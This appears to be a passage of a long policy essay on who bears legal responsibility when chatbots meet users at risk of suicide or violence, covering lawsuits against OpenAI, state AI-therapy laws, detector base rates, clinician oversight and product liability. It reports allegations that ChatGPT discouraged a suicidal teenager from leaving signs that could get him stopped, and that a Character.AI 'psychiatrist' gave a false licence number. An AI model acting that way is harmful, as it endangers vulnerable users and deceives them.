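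Oregon's attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026, repeats some of the allegations. According to Freedom Bunker's *Oregon Hits OpenAI With $2 Billion Lawsuit That Cites Chilling Chats* (2026), he says that Adam wanted to leave signs of his preparations where someone might find them and stop him, and that ChatGPT discouraged him. If that is true, the system failed to act and also made it harder for other people to intervene.

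OpenAI denies responsibility, blames Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT, and has told the court that ChatGPT directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*, a late-2026 list of lawsuits against the company, includes the parents' claims and OpenAI's denial but no ruling.

Both sides' numbers could be right. A system can recommend a crisis line a hundred times, and software can count hundreds of alarming messages, without anyone phoning the user's mother. The counselor would have said some of the same things to the man who planned to kill himself at the weekend, but by Thursday evening she would also have been trying to find somebody to stay with him.

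The parents of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Lebanon, make this their central complaint. They say he asked ChatGPT about ending his life in the early hours of March 30, 2026, and died 23 days later. "I was asleep in the same house, yet it didn't wake anyone up," his mother says in LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026). The family has not yet proved its allegations in court either.

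### What OpenAI now says it does

OpenAI treats threats to others and threats to oneself differently. In *Helping people when they need it most*, published in August 2025, the company said that when it detects users planning to harm others, it sends their conversations to a small team that can ban accounts. The team may refer a case to the police if it finds an imminent threat of serious physical harm. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police at the time, out of respect for users' privacy.

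OpenAI announced alerts for parents the following month. A parent who has linked an account to a teenager's can get a message if the company sees signs of acute distress. Adults can name a trusted contact for OpenAI to alert. This would help the man with the weekend plan only if he had already named someone, whereas his counselor could decide on Thursday to phone his wife.

OpenAI has loosened its criteria for reporting threats to others. Its current policy, *Our commitment to community safety*, provides for deeper investigation of serious cases, with structured criteria and advice from mental health and behavioural experts. The company notifies the police when it sees an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". A user no longer has to mention a target, a weapon and a time for the company to consider the risk imminent. O'Leary also promised direct contacts with Canadian police, better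 detection of banned users who return, and referrals to local helplines.

Other companies do less, or have published less. Anthropic said in late 2025 that it uses software to check conversations with its chatbot, Claude, for signs of suicide risk and to show the user a banner with helplines. The banner helps users who are willing to call a helpline.

The referral policy is a form of backing, but OpenAI set the threshold, applies it, and can change it. Tim Marple, who worked on the company's investigations team in 2024, complained to Bond that the people who check AI safety systems are the same people who make money from them. Canada's justice minister threatened legislation in February, according to BetaKit's *OpenAI says it would have reported Tumbler Ridge shooter to police*, but the threat itself creates no legal duty to act.

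### Laws on crisis protocols

Two American states require companies to act when a user talks about suicide. New York's law on AI companions took effect in November 2025, and California's, SB 243, in January 2026. Both laws apply to chatbots that keep up something like a relationship with the user. They clearly cover apps like Character.AI, but it is less certain how far they cover general assistants.

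New York requires a company to make reasonable efforts to detect and address expressions of suicidal thoughts or self-harm, including by referring the user to a crisis service. The company must also regularly remind users that the chatbot isn't human. The state attorney general can seek penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

Companies may run companion chatbots in California only if they have a protocol for preventing the chatbots from producing content about suicide or self-harm. The protocol must include a notice that refers users who express suicidal thoughts to a hotline or crisis text line. Companies must publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report every year how often they sent such notices. A user who is injured because a company broke the law can sue for at least $1,000 per violation. Users of companion apps therefore have a rule with a penalty attached, as the nurse's patient did,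 and they do not have to prove the standard of care.

Neither law requires the company to contact another person or find out afterwards whether the user is alive, and neither covers threats to other people. If ChatGPT did refer Adam Raine to help more than 100 times, it may have done most of what a notice requirement involves.

| | A licensed counselor | An AI company |
|---|---|---|
| The client threatens somebody else | In most American states, reasonable steps to protect the victim or some narrower version of that duty | No established duty; OpenAI has its own policy on telling the police |
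| The client may kill himself | Reasonable steps to prevent it, starting with an assessment of the danger | In New York and California, a crisis protocol for companion chatbots |
| The client stops replying | Follow-up, and no abandonment | No general duty to follow up |
| Who can punish a failure | A licensing board and the courts | Attorneys general and, in some cases, users who sue |

Companies can also fall short of a referral rule. Oregon's complaint against OpenAI cites tests by Common Sense Media, which rates media and technology for families. Its testers sent ChatGPT for Teens, a version for users aged 13 to 18, more than 200 prompts that called for a crisis response. A quarter of the replies contained no hotline, named professional or other medical resource. As the plaintiff, Oregon has chosen evidence that helps its case, but the rate is close to the 20 percent of inappropriate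 replies that Moore and his colleagues found in other systems in 2025.

### Who else may read the conversation

If companies had to act more often, more people would read what users write. A therapist's client has fairly strong legal protection against this. In *Jaffee v. Redmond* (1996), the US Supreme Court held that a licensed psychotherapist can't be forced to reveal confidential conversations with a patient in federal court. Conversations with ChatGPT have no such privilege, as Altman said in a 2025 interview, though he thought they should.

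OpenAI asked Corley to keep the Tumbler Ridge conversations sealed, citing the Canadian police investigation, a federal law on stored communications, and privacy in British Columbia. She rejected all three reasons in a December order, according to Infobae's *Una jueza de California rechazó ocultar las conversaciones de ChatGPT* (2026). She let the parties black out one name and instructions for making explosives and other weapons, and ordered them to file the rest of the complaints publicly by December 8. OpenAI has its own interest in secrecy, apart from its users' privacy, because the records may show what its employees knew. It is also challenging an order from British Columbia's privacy commissioner to hand over documents about the shooter's interactions with ChatGPT, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026).

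Other users are suing OpenAI because they think too many people can see their chats. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* reports that two of them allege the company misled them about privacy while outside firms reviewed millions of conversations. A company facing both kinds of suit has to guess which will cost it more, and that guess may not lead it to help the man in danger.

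If people know that a chatbot may report them, some won't confide in it. Al-Sibai, a reporter for the technology site Futurism, wrote that many people were furious when OpenAI first disclosed that it might refer users to the police. Angry posts don't show that anyone stopped confiding in ChatGPT, but Edwards's finding that mandatory duty-to-warn laws raised homicide rates, though uncertain, gives a reason to worry that some people will. The worry is greater for a chatbot if some of its users chose it because they couldn't face telling a person.

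The deterrent effect depends on what users believe, though. Most adults don't know which body disciplines their doctor, and they probably know even less about OpenAI's referral criteria. A rule that users haven't heard of can't deter them, but it lets them confide under a false impression. According to Kitson, supporters of independent oversight say companies should at least tell users whether anyone monitors their chats and when the company might pass them to the police. The law professor Michael Geist would put openness first, and in *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026) he opposes responding to Tumbler Ridge by demanding more reports to the police.

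A duty to report can also give companies a reason not to monitor chats. The families can plead that OpenAI knew about Van Rootselaar because it had built a system to find people like her and paid employees to read what the system flagged. A company that didn't scan chats would have had no flagged account to explain. A law could remove this incentive by requiring monitoring, but the civil rights lawyer Jenin Younes argues that such a requirement could violate users' constitutional rights.

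American law already takes a middle course with images of child sexual abuse. Online services must report any they learn of, but don't have to search for them. The reports go to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a nonprofit clearinghouse that passes them to the police. A similar body could receive reports of violent threats and employ people trained to assess them. But an abusive image is usually illegal in itself, whereas a sentence about shooting someone may come from a novelist. Fazl Barez, an AI safety researcher at Oxford, told Kitson that current technology can't reliably tell a novelist from someone planning a crime. He thinks a credible threat shows only in patterns across many sessions.

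### A hundred people in a million

Suppose a chatbot has one million users, and 100 of them are about to seriously hurt themselves or somebody else. The company's detector catches 90 percent of those people and wrongly flags only 1 percent of everyone else. These numbers are invented, and the detector is probably better than any that a company has.

| | Users | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
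| In danger | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Not in danger | 999,900 | 9,999 | 989,901 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 10,089 | 989,911 |

Of the 10,089 people flagged, only 90 are in danger, or about one in 112. The detector is right about nearly everybody, but so many people are not in danger that its rare mistakes about them far outnumber its correct alerts. For half of the alerts to be right, it could wrongly flag only about one in 11,000 safe users.

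If the company called the police on every alert, officers would visit 111 people who were fine for each one who wasn't. Some of those visits would do harm, because a frightened person in a crisis may react badly to armed strangers at the door. Sharma also warns that biased training data could lead these tools to flag minority groups more often.

Human reviewers can remove many of the false alerts. At ten minutes each, reading all 10,089 conversations would take one person about 42 working weeks. Suppose the reviewers recognise 90 percent of the real cases and uphold one false alert in ten. They would refer 81 people in danger and about 1,000 who were not, so about one referral in 13 would be correct. Reviewers read the same text as the detector, so both may mistake a novelist's violent chapter for a real case.

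The result also depends heavily on what counts as danger. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. If all of them counted as in danger, that would be 1,500 people in a million, and about one in eight of the same detector's alerts would be correct. But most people who talk about suicide don't attempt it that week, so this broader definition is more useful for deciding whom to ask gently how they are than for deciding who needs emergency services.

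The acceptable number of false alarms depends on what the company does in response to an alarm. Answering "Are you safe tonight?" takes a safe user a few seconds, and troubling 111 people this way to reach one in danger is well worth it. Waking a parent at two in the morning is a greater burden, and sending the police is greater still. The base-rate objection is therefore strong against automatic calls to the police but weak against a rule that makes the chatbot ask. A reasonable rule might require the chatbot to ask on slight evidence, and the company to wait for much better evidence before it contacts anyone else.

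### What the counselor knows

The counselor's suspicions are more likely to be right than the chatbot's, even if she is worse at detecting danger. Suppose 5 of her 50 clients are in danger. She notices 90 percent of them but wrongly suspects 10 percent of the others, ten times the chatbot's error rate. She would suspect four or five people who were in danger and four or five who weren't, so she would be right about half the time. She has this advantage because people seldom see a counselor unless something is wrong, whereas they often open ChatGPT for tasks like fixing a spreadsheet.

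She has also talked with this man for two months. She can hear that his voice is flatter than last week, and she knows that his wife is at home and that his brother is not someone to call. If she is unsure, she can ask him. Her mistakes also do less harm, because she can try his wife or a colleague before she tries the police.

An AI company can match some of this. Its chatbot can ask follow-up questions at any hour without getting tired, and the company may have a longer record of the user than the counselor does. British Columbia and the school district told the court that Van Rootselaar's account history ran to more than 29,000 messages. A company with that much information about a user can hardly claim she was a stranger, although having the messages doesn't mean it understood them.

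The base-rate argument also helps OpenAI less in the Tumbler Ridge case than it would in general. According to Van Dort's *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), about a dozen employees had reviewed Van Rootselaar's posts. By then she was one of a much smaller group that the company had already picked out from hundreds of millions of users. The employees had to judge one person on the evidence in front of them, which is the kind of judgment therapists must make under *Tarasoff*. Therapists often get it wrong, as Justice Mosk pointed out, and the law doesn't punish them for an honest mistake.

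The requirement that a threat be "imminent" made a referral unlikely from the start. Van Rootselaar attacked the school eight months after OpenAI closed her account, so nobody reading her messages in June could have concluded that an attack was days away. A counselor who judged a client's threat serious but not immediate could have seen the client again the next week and revised that judgment. OpenAI closed Van Rootselaar's account and didn't recognize her when she returned under another one.

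## Could a supervising clinician or the company act as guarantor for an AI system?

A clinician who had taken responsibility for Van Rootselaar's conversations would have had a reason to see her again and would have risked losing their licence. Several American states now want a licensed person to be responsible for any AI system that does a therapist's work. Other lawmakers, and most of the families now in court, would rather hold the company responsible, because it built the system and earns money from it.

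### Reserving therapy for licensed people

Illinois's *Public Act 104-0054*, in force since August 1, 2025, prohibits anyone from offering therapy to the public, including through AI on the internet, unless a licensed professional conducts it. The professional may use AI for administrative work such as scheduling and billing, and for "supplementary support" such as keeping therapy notes. She keeps "full responsibility" for everything the system produces, and needs the client's written consent before using it on a recorded session. She may not let it make therapeutic decisions on its own, produce a treatment plan that she hasn't approved, detect emotions, or communicate therapeutically with clients. The state can impose fines of up to $10,000 per violation.

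The act's definition of therapeutic communication includes offering "emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress. So if the man with the weekend plan got a chatbot from his clinic that wrote "I'm worried about you," his counselor would probably be breaking Illinois law. But the definition covers only clinical or professional settings, and the act exempts self-help materials that don't claim to be therapy, so a general assistant that never calls itself a therapist may well fall outside the act. If so, ChatGPT can legally express concern to a man in Illinois with no clinician behind it, but his clinic's chatbot can't, even though it has one.

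Nevada's governor signed a similar law, AB 406, on June 5, 2025. It bars companies from offering AI systems designed to provide professional mental health care and from claiming that a system can provide it, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Nevada Passes Law Limiting AI Use for Mental and Behavioral Healthcare* (2025). Therapists may use AI only for administrative tasks, such as organizing session notes, and must check the summaries it writes. The bill tracker PolicyRisk reports that a therapist who breaks these rules commits unprofessional conduct and can be disciplined by her board. Gigafact's *Does Nevada ban AI therapists?* (2025) reports that violators face a civil penalty of up to $15,000 and that public schools may not use AI to do a school counselor's mental health work.

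In November 2026, Ruder counted seven states, including Illinois and Nevada, that ban AI therapy chatbots, but two of the seven don't ban the chatbots themselves. National Law Review's *AI in Psychotherapy* (2026) compares the statutes and finds large differences.

| State | Main restriction |
|---|---|
| Illinois | Only licensed people may provide therapy; AI may not communicate therapeutically with clients |
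| Nevada | Nobody may offer an AI system as a provider of therapy; therapists may use AI only for administration |
| Maine | A qualified professional must provide therapy, and must approve AI-generated treatment plans |
| Rhode Island | A qualified professional must provide therapy, and with few exceptions may not use AI to determine treatment |
| Vermont | A qualified professional must provide therapy |
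| Colorado | Nobody may present AI as a therapist; a therapist may let AI talk to clients only while she takes part herself |
| Tennessee | Nobody may present AI as a mental health professional |

Colorado's requirement that the therapist take part in real time, described in National Law Review's *Colorado Joins Other State AI Leaders in Regulating the Use of AI* (2026), also rules out most chatbots that patients would use between appointments. Tennessee's law covers only advertising and other claims to the public, with penalties of up to $5,000 per violation, according to Mondaq's *Tennessee Joins States Regulating Use Of AI In Mental Health*. Utah permits mental health chatbots as long as they disclose that they are AI.

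California nearly joined the stricter states. Its legislature passed SB 903 in final votes of 74 to 1 in the Assembly and 40 to 0 in the Senate, according to LegiScan's *CA SB903*. The bill would have barred AI from conducting psychotherapy directly unless the Food and Drug Administration had cleared the system, and would have required a licensed professional to approve AI-generated diagnoses, treatment plans and triage decisions. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 30, 2026. According to Holland & Knight's *Keeping Humans In The Loop* (2026), he thought its definitions were so broad that they would harm legitimate clinical tools, and he objected to requiring direct approval of routine screening results. Senator Steve Padilla, who wrote the bill, plans to reintroduce it.

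On the same deadline, Newsom signed a milder bill, AB 1979, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. It requires clinics and doctors to take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed person exercises independent judgment when AI informs a patient's care, and it bars them from letting AI perform a licensed person's functions on its own. Medical boards can punish violations as unprofessional conduct.

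Most of these laws remove expressions of concern that have no professional behind them, rather than giving the chatbot a guarantor. This protects people who would otherwise have relied on those expressions. But banning the chatbot doesn't provide a counselor to someone who can't afford one or faces a three-month wait.

### How much a clinician can read

The alternative to a ban is to allow the chatbot and make a clinician responsible for what it says. Suppose a mental health chatbot holds 100,000 conversations a day and a clinician has to read each one. At three minutes per conversation, that takes 5,000 hours, a full day's work for 625 clinicians. If they work five days a week and the chatbot runs all seven, the company has to employ 875.

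Each clinician would read 160 conversations a day, or about 40,000 a year. If one conversation in 10,000 comes from somebody in danger, she would see about four such conversations a year. She would have three minutes to recognise each one among conversations about ordinary problems, such as annoyance with a landlord or trouble sleeping. Nobody stays alert for that long when the cases they are looking for are so rare.

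A company could use software to choose which conversations she reads. The detector from the earlier example caught 90 percent of people in danger and wrongly flagged 1 percent of everyone else, so it would flag about 1,009 of the day's 100,000 conversations. At ten minutes each, 21 clinicians could read them all, and each would find a real case every two or three days. But ten people in danger wrote to the chatbot that day, and the software flagged nine. No clinician saw the tenth conversation, so it would make little sense to take away a clinician's licence over it.

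Reviewers also read conversations only after they happen. A reviewer on Friday morning could still help a man who wrote on Thursday night about a plan for the weekend, if she had a way to reach him, but she would be too late for someone who meant to act within the hour.

### The person nearest the machine

Such a reviewer may become what the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a moral crumple zone. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares people who oversee automated systems to the part of a car that is built to collapse in a crash. The car's crumple zone protects the driver, while the nearest human to an automated system protects the technology and the company behind it by taking the blame for failures they may have had very little control over.

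One of Elish's cases is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009 with 228 people aboard. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched itself off, and the pilots, suddenly in control and badly confused, stalled the plane. The pilots did make mistakes, but airlines had come to rely on automation that did most of the flying and left pilots with little practice for the rare times it stopped. Elish thinks explanations centred on pilot error obscure this.

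In 2018, a self-driving car that Uber was testing in Arizona killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable, and the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, pleaded guilty to endangerment. Crash investigators found that Vasquez had been looking at her phone, but they also faulted Uber for doing too little about the inattention that comes from watching a machine that usually drives well.

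The clinician who reads 40,000 conversations a year is in a similar position. If she misses one of the four that matter, the transcript will show her name and perhaps the sentence she skimmed. A jury that reads only that conversation, slowly, will wonder how she missed it.

One reply is that a supervisor could answer for an AI system because supervisors already answer for other people's work. Counselors in training see clients before they are fully licensed, and experienced doctors are responsible for the residents who treat patients overnight, including on a resident's first night. Few people consider this unfair, even though the supervisor isn't in the room.

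Supervising trainees is reasonable partly because each supervisor has only a few, and state rules often limit the number. Six trainees who each see 20 clients a week hold 120 sessions, while the reviewer must check 800 conversations a week. A supervisor can also sit in on a session, teach a trainee who handles suicidal clients badly, or stop her from seeing them. The reviewer can't retrain the model, so at best she can report the problem to the company and hope that an engineer reads the report. A trainee also worries about her own career, so the supervisor isn't the only person with a reason to be careful.

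Software has the advantage over trainees that one correction can remove a mistake everywhere. Trainees each make different mistakes, while a flawed model makes the same kind in every conversation. Only the company can correct the model, though.

Supervision looks much better when the clinician knows the people she is responsible for. Suppose the counselor's 50 clients each talk to the clinic's chatbot twice a week. She could read all 100 conversations in five hours a week. That is a lot of unpaid work on top of a full caseload, but a clinic could pay her for it. She would notice things that a stranger would miss, and she would know how to reach her clients. A clinician can be a real guarantor under these conditions if she has time to read the conversations and the authority to switch the chatbot off.

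The law may still leave the supervising clinician with more blame than control. A defendant can sometimes escape liability by pointing to a superseding cause, a later event that breaks the link between its conduct and the harm. California already bars companies and users from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, according to LegiScan's *Bill Text* of AB 2575. That bill would also have barred them from arguing that a clinician's failure to override the system was a superseding cause. They could still have asked a court to assign her part of the fault, according to the committee analysis in the California Legislature's *AB 2575*.

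Newsom vetoed AB 2575 on the same day as SB 903. The bill would also have protected workers from retaliation when they disagreed with a system. Holland & Knight reports that he objected to the standard of proof and to having the labor commissioner judge clinical questions. Nonalgorithmic's *California kept clinical judgment in the law* (2026), a commentary by Azra Bihorac, points out that his veto message did not discuss the liability provision. A California company therefore can't blame an AI system for what the system did, but it can still try to hold the counselor responsible for not intervening.

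### Suing the company for carelessness

A company has much more control over a chatbot's behaviour than any reviewer does. It chooses the model, the instructions and the detector, and decides how many people to hire. It could be liable in negligence for those choices, but the family of the man with the weekend plan would have to prove the same four things against the company as against the counselor.

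The company may deny that it owed the man any duty, as OpenAI denies in the Tumbler Ridge cases that it had to protect the victims. Breach is also hard to prove. Other counselors can testify about what a competent counselor does, but chatbot makers don't belong to a settled profession with its own standard. Lawyers can point to rival companies' practices, the company's own published policies, or a statute such as California's SB 243, which requires a crisis protocol for companion chatbots. Causation is as hard to prove as in any suicide case.

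The incentives also change, because the nurse decides each night whether to get up, while a company decides once for all its users. Suppose a crisis service, with people who can phone a user or his relatives, would cost a company $20 million and prevent 40 deaths each year. If families sued over 5 percent of those deaths and recovered $5 million each time, going without the service would cost the company $10 million a year (40 × 0.05 × $5 million). A company concerned purely with money would build the service only if more than 10 percent of the deaths led to successful suits.

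About 2 or 3 percent of negligent medical injuries led to malpractice claims. The share could be higher for chatbots, because families can find the conversation on a phone, or lower, because many families will never think to look. Bad publicity also adds to the company's costs.

### Is a chatbot a product?

Under product liability, the family would not have to prove what a careful company would have done. If a product is defective and injures someone, its maker has to pay even if the company took reasonable care, though in practice American courts often judge a design by asking whether a safer alternative was feasible. That test suits chatbots rather well because, unlike the counselor's session, the exchange can be rerun. An engineer can send the man's messages to a modified version of the system many times and see whether it would have asked if he was safe.

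But courts have traditionally applied these rules to things, not to information. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after relying on an encyclopedia of mushrooms to decide what to eat. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in the book were not a product. In 2021, the European Union's top court ruled similarly on an Austrian newspaper's health tip, which told readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes. The court held that the inaccurate advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

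A chatbot that gives bad advice looks a lot like the mushroom book. *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the Florida case in which the defendants also raised the free-speech defence, is the best-known attempt to get around this problem. Megan Garcia's son, Sewell Setzer, was 14 when he killed himself in 2024, after months of conversations on Character.AI.

In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of the case go forward. She treated the app as a product for claims based on defects in the app itself, but not for claims based on the ideas or expressions in it. The alleged defects included the failure to confirm users' ages and the lack of good ways to report problems. She also allowed a negligence claim, because the defendants had allegedly created a foreseeable risk by releasing the app, and let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged maker of a component.

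Her distinction applies to displayed concern. The sentence "I'm worried about you" is an expression, so on her reasoning a family probably couldn't sue over it alone. They could bring a product liability claim over the app's failure to act afterwards, if it had no way of noticing that a user was suicidal or kept him in a role-play when it should have stopped. But a language model produces its words and its safety behaviour by the same process, so lawyers can keep arguing over whether a bad reply is a defect or an expression.

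The parties agreed to settle in January 2026 on undisclosed terms. The ruling is one trial judge's decision about whether a complaint could proceed, and no other judge has to follow it. Judge Corley in California, for example, is free to accept OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service.

Some legislators want to settle the question by statute. A New Jersey bill, A5607, would define chatbots as products and make providers liable for any injury a user suffers from using them, even if the providers had taken all reasonable care, according to National Law Review's *New Jersey Bill Would Treat AI Chatbots as Products*. Neither house has passed it. Liability that broad could produce a chatbot version of defensive medicine, because a company that has to pay for every injury and earns nothing extra for helping someone has good reason to make its system recite a hotline number and end the conversation.

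### Europe's new rules

The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, treats software as a product and expressly covers AI systems. Member states have until December 9, 2026, to put it into national law, and it applies to products placed on the market after that date.

The directive would help the man's family because they would have to prove only a defect, damage, and a causal link, not carelessness. A product is defective if it lacks the safety people are entitled to expect, and courts can consider the needs of the group it is meant for. Damage includes death, physical injury, and medically recognised harm to psychological health. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and if the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the company proves otherwise. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the family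 may only have to show that a defect or causal link is likely.

Companies can't avoid this liability through their terms of service. If the maker is outside the EU, the family can sue the importer or the maker's authorised representative, so there should normally be someone they can take to a European court.

The directive's preamble, however, excludes information as such from the definition of a product. Someone who follows a chatbot's bad advice may therefore face the same argument as the newspaper reader with the horseradish. Lawyers for users will reply that a chatbot, unlike a newspaper, can ask users how they are feeling and adapt what it says next to the answer. No court has yet decided this question under the new directive.

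### New York's bill on notices

New York's bill S7263A, *An Act to amend the general business law* (New York State Senate, 2025), would remove part of the defence that disclaimers give companies. It would forbid operators to knowingly let a chatbot impersonate a licensed professional where a person would break the law by doing so. The bill covers lawyers and many health professions, including medicine and nursing. Operators couldn't escape liability by telling users that they were talking to a chatbot, and the law would treat them as knowing that a chatbot can't lawfully practise.

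Lawmakers have narrowed the bill, which originally let people sue for actual damages. The Business Council's *S.7263 (Gonzalez) / A.65450-A (Zaccaro)* (2026), a memo from New York's business lobby, objected in April that the original bill created strict liability even for companies that had been honest with users about the AI, and asked for a bill limited to impersonation. The amended version has that limit. It also excuses an operator whose users deliberately get around its safeguards, exempts developers that only license their technology to an operator, and leaves enforcement to the attorney general.

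New York's S07263 isn't law. The Senate amended the bill on May 26, 2026, but didn't pass it that day. LegiScan's *NY S07263* shows that the Senate sent it to the Rules Committee on June 5, and it was still there in early September. New York's two-year legislative session ends with the year, so the sponsors will have to start again in January unless both houses pass the bill first.

If it did pass, it would work well against cases like Emilie, the Character.AI psychiatrist who gave a Pennsylvania investigator a false licence number. An investigator can find such a breach in ten minutes by asking the chatbot about its licence. The maximum penalty of $15,000 a day comes to about $5.5 million a year, which is a serious sum for a small app but not for a large company. Like the other laws on borrowed titles, though, the bill would still allow a chatbot that claims no licence to say it is worried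 and then do nothing.

### A duty of loyalty

Negligence and product liability law deal with harm, so they offer little protection against a company that uses a display of concern for its own profit. Suppose the man writes at two in the morning that he is lonely, and the chatbot replies warmly and keeps him talking because users who talk longer are more likely to pay. He might suffer no provable harm and still have good reason to feel used.

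In *Information Fiduciaries and the First Amendment* (2016), Yale constitutional law professor Jack Balkin argued that the law should treat many online companies as information fiduciaries, with a duty not to use what they learn from users against them. The law makes doctors and lawyers fiduciaries because people have to tell them things that could hurt them in order to get help, and can't check what happens to the information. Balkin argued that many online companies are in a similar position. They know a great deal about their users, who can't see how the companies work, and they invite users to trust them.

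He also had a constitutional reason. A state can punish a lawyer for revealing a client's secrets without violating her freedom of speech, because she has a special relationship with the client. If online companies have a similar relationship with their users, the First Amendment should be less of an obstacle to regulating what they do with the users' information.

Balkin didn't want these duties to be as broad as a doctor's, since people expect less of a search engine than of a surgeon. Companies could still sell advertising. As an example of a breach, he and the law professor Jonathan Zittrain described a map service that recommends a route as the best because a pancake restaurant on it has paid. A chatbot would break the same duty if it told the lonely man that it cared about him and then recommended a therapy app that had paid for the mention.

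Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised the idea in *A Skeptical View of Information Fiduciaries* (2019), partly because these companies already owe loyalty to somebody else. Most large American companies incorporate in Delaware, where directors have fiduciary duties to the corporation and its shareholders. When the interests of users and shareholders conflict, a director can't be loyal to both.

Balkin replies that company law has never let directors break other laws to make money, so they would have to obey a law protecting users just as they obey laws against pollution. Some investment managers are large public companies and still owe their clients fiduciary duties. OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, so their directors must weigh a stated public purpose against shareholders' interests, but Delaware gives users no right to sue over how they do it. The conflict between shareholders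 and users is therefore real today, though a statute could resolve it if it clearly put users first. Khan and Pozen fairly complain that Balkin's proposal was vague about this.

Their other main objection, which is harder to answer, is that a company that makes its money by holding people's attention and selling access to it has interests that constantly conflict with theirs. A weak duty of loyalty would forbid a few outrages but leave the business as it is, while a strong one would require a different business. Khan and Pozen would rather legislators confront the business model directly, for example by restricting targeted advertising or breaking up dominant companies. They worried that the reassuring word "fiduciary" would make such reforms look unnecessary.

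How much this matters for a chatbot depends on how the company behind it makes money. If a clinic pays a fixed fee for the chatbot, the company has little reason to prolong conversations. A companion app that sells subscriptions to lonely people profits from their attachment, and displaying concern helps keep them attached.

The study of annuity sales gives Balkin some support, because the brokers' fiduciary duty had some effect despite the company's interest in profit. But an annuity has a price and a return that researchers can compare. To show that a chatbot's warmth was disloyal, a plaintiff would have to learn what the company intended when it trained the system, and the best evidence of that is in the company's own files.

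New York has taken the more direct approach for children. A law that Governor Kathy Hochul signed on October 28, 2026, effective January 1, bars chatbots from presenting themselves to minors as human or "capable of human emotions", flattering them, or claiming a personal or professional relationship with them, according to Legal 500's *New York Enacts AI Chatbot Safeguards For Minors* (2026). The law does not require proof of motive. The attorney general can seek up to $25,000 per violation, and any contract clause that waives the company's liability is void, according to Sheppard's *New York Takes A.I.(m) At AI Chatbots That Interact With Kids* (2026).

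A direct rule also restricts useful behaviour. A chatbot is not allowed to bring up a minor's emotions beyond what it needs to answer the prompt. If a 16-year-old writes that she wants to die, asking whether she is safe is surely part of answering. But if she writes that she has given away her guitar and won't need it any more, a cautious company might decide that its chatbot should not ask. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst quoted in Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*, says the law leaves it unclear "where ordinary conversational responsiveness ends and prohibited behavior begins."

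### Scoring the options

Incentives can back displayed concern only if an identifiable party bears the loss, there is a real chance of discovery, the sanction matters to that party, and that party has the power to act. The table scores each arrangement on these conditions under current law or, for the proposals, as if they had passed.

| Guarantor | Identifiable? | Likely discovery? | Sanction that matters? | Power to act? |
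|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician who reviews strangers' conversations in bulk | Yes | Partly: the transcript names her, if anyone looks | Yes: her licence | No: she can't read everything or change the system |
| Clinician whose own clients use the chatbot | Yes | Partly: colleagues and the client's file | Yes: her licence | Yes, if she has time and can switch it off |
| Company, under negligence or American product liability | Yes, but its duty is in dispute | Partly: transcripts, if families sue | Partly: up to what it owns | Yes over the system, little over the user |
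| Company, under the EU directive | Yes | Better: courts can order disclosure | Partly: up to what it owns | Yes over the system, little over the user |
| Company, under S7263A | Yes | Yes: an investigator can ask the chatbot | Depends on the company's size | Yes, but it need only prevent impersonation |
| Company, under a duty of loyalty | Yes | Poor: the evidence is inside the company | Depends on the statute | Yes over the system |

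Adding up the scores would be a mistake, because a guarantor that completely fails one condition may be useless however well it meets the others. The clinician who reviews in bulk meets more conditions than one might expect, but she is still the worst choice in the table. Threatening her licence gives her a reason to look frightened, flag everything, or find another job, none of which helps the man.

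The company is the better guarantor for failures that a change to the system could have prevented, such as a detector that misses too many people or a character that stays in role when a user mentions suicide. It is a poor guarantor for the follow-up the man needs at home on Friday morning, unless the law also requires it to employ or pay somebody who can visit or phone him. A clinician can do that follow-up well, but only for as many people as she can keep track of.

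The company and a clinician could share the role of guarantor if the law made clear when responsibility passes from one to the other. The company would be responsible for every conversation until a clinician accepted it, including the tenth one that its software failed to flag. The clinician would then be responsible for what she did next, with the man's transcript in front of her and a way to reach him. Hospitals already work roughly like this at shift changes, and patients come to harm when neither shift is sure who was supposed to check.

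## Could an AI system itself be licensed, insured or held to duties?

In Utah, an AI system run by the health technology company Doctronic already does a small part of a doctor's job by deciding whether patients can renew their prescriptions. According to the Associated Press's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026), state and federal law technically don't allow this, but Utah waived the requirements and the Food and Drug Administration has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene.

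Suppose Ruth, the tired patient who is losing weight, takes amlodipine for high blood pressure and has run out of refills. She proves her identity online and photographs the pill bottle, and the software checks her prescription against a national network of pharmacy records. It asks whether the drug is working, what else she takes, and whether her health has changed. If her answers fit its guidelines, it renews the drug for 30, 60 or 90 days. If something looks wrong, it must refer her to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

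The software's job is to make a decision, not to comfort Ruth, so the pilot doesn't test displayed concern. But passing her to a doctor is a way to protect her, and Utah had to decide who would be responsible if the software failed to do it.

### Utah's agreement with Doctronic

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for one company's product while the state studies it. Doctronic signed a 12-month agreement of this kind in October 2025. As long as the company keeps to its terms, the state's licensing division won't treat the renewals as unlawful practice. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, an agreement "does not license AI companies to practice a regulated profession."

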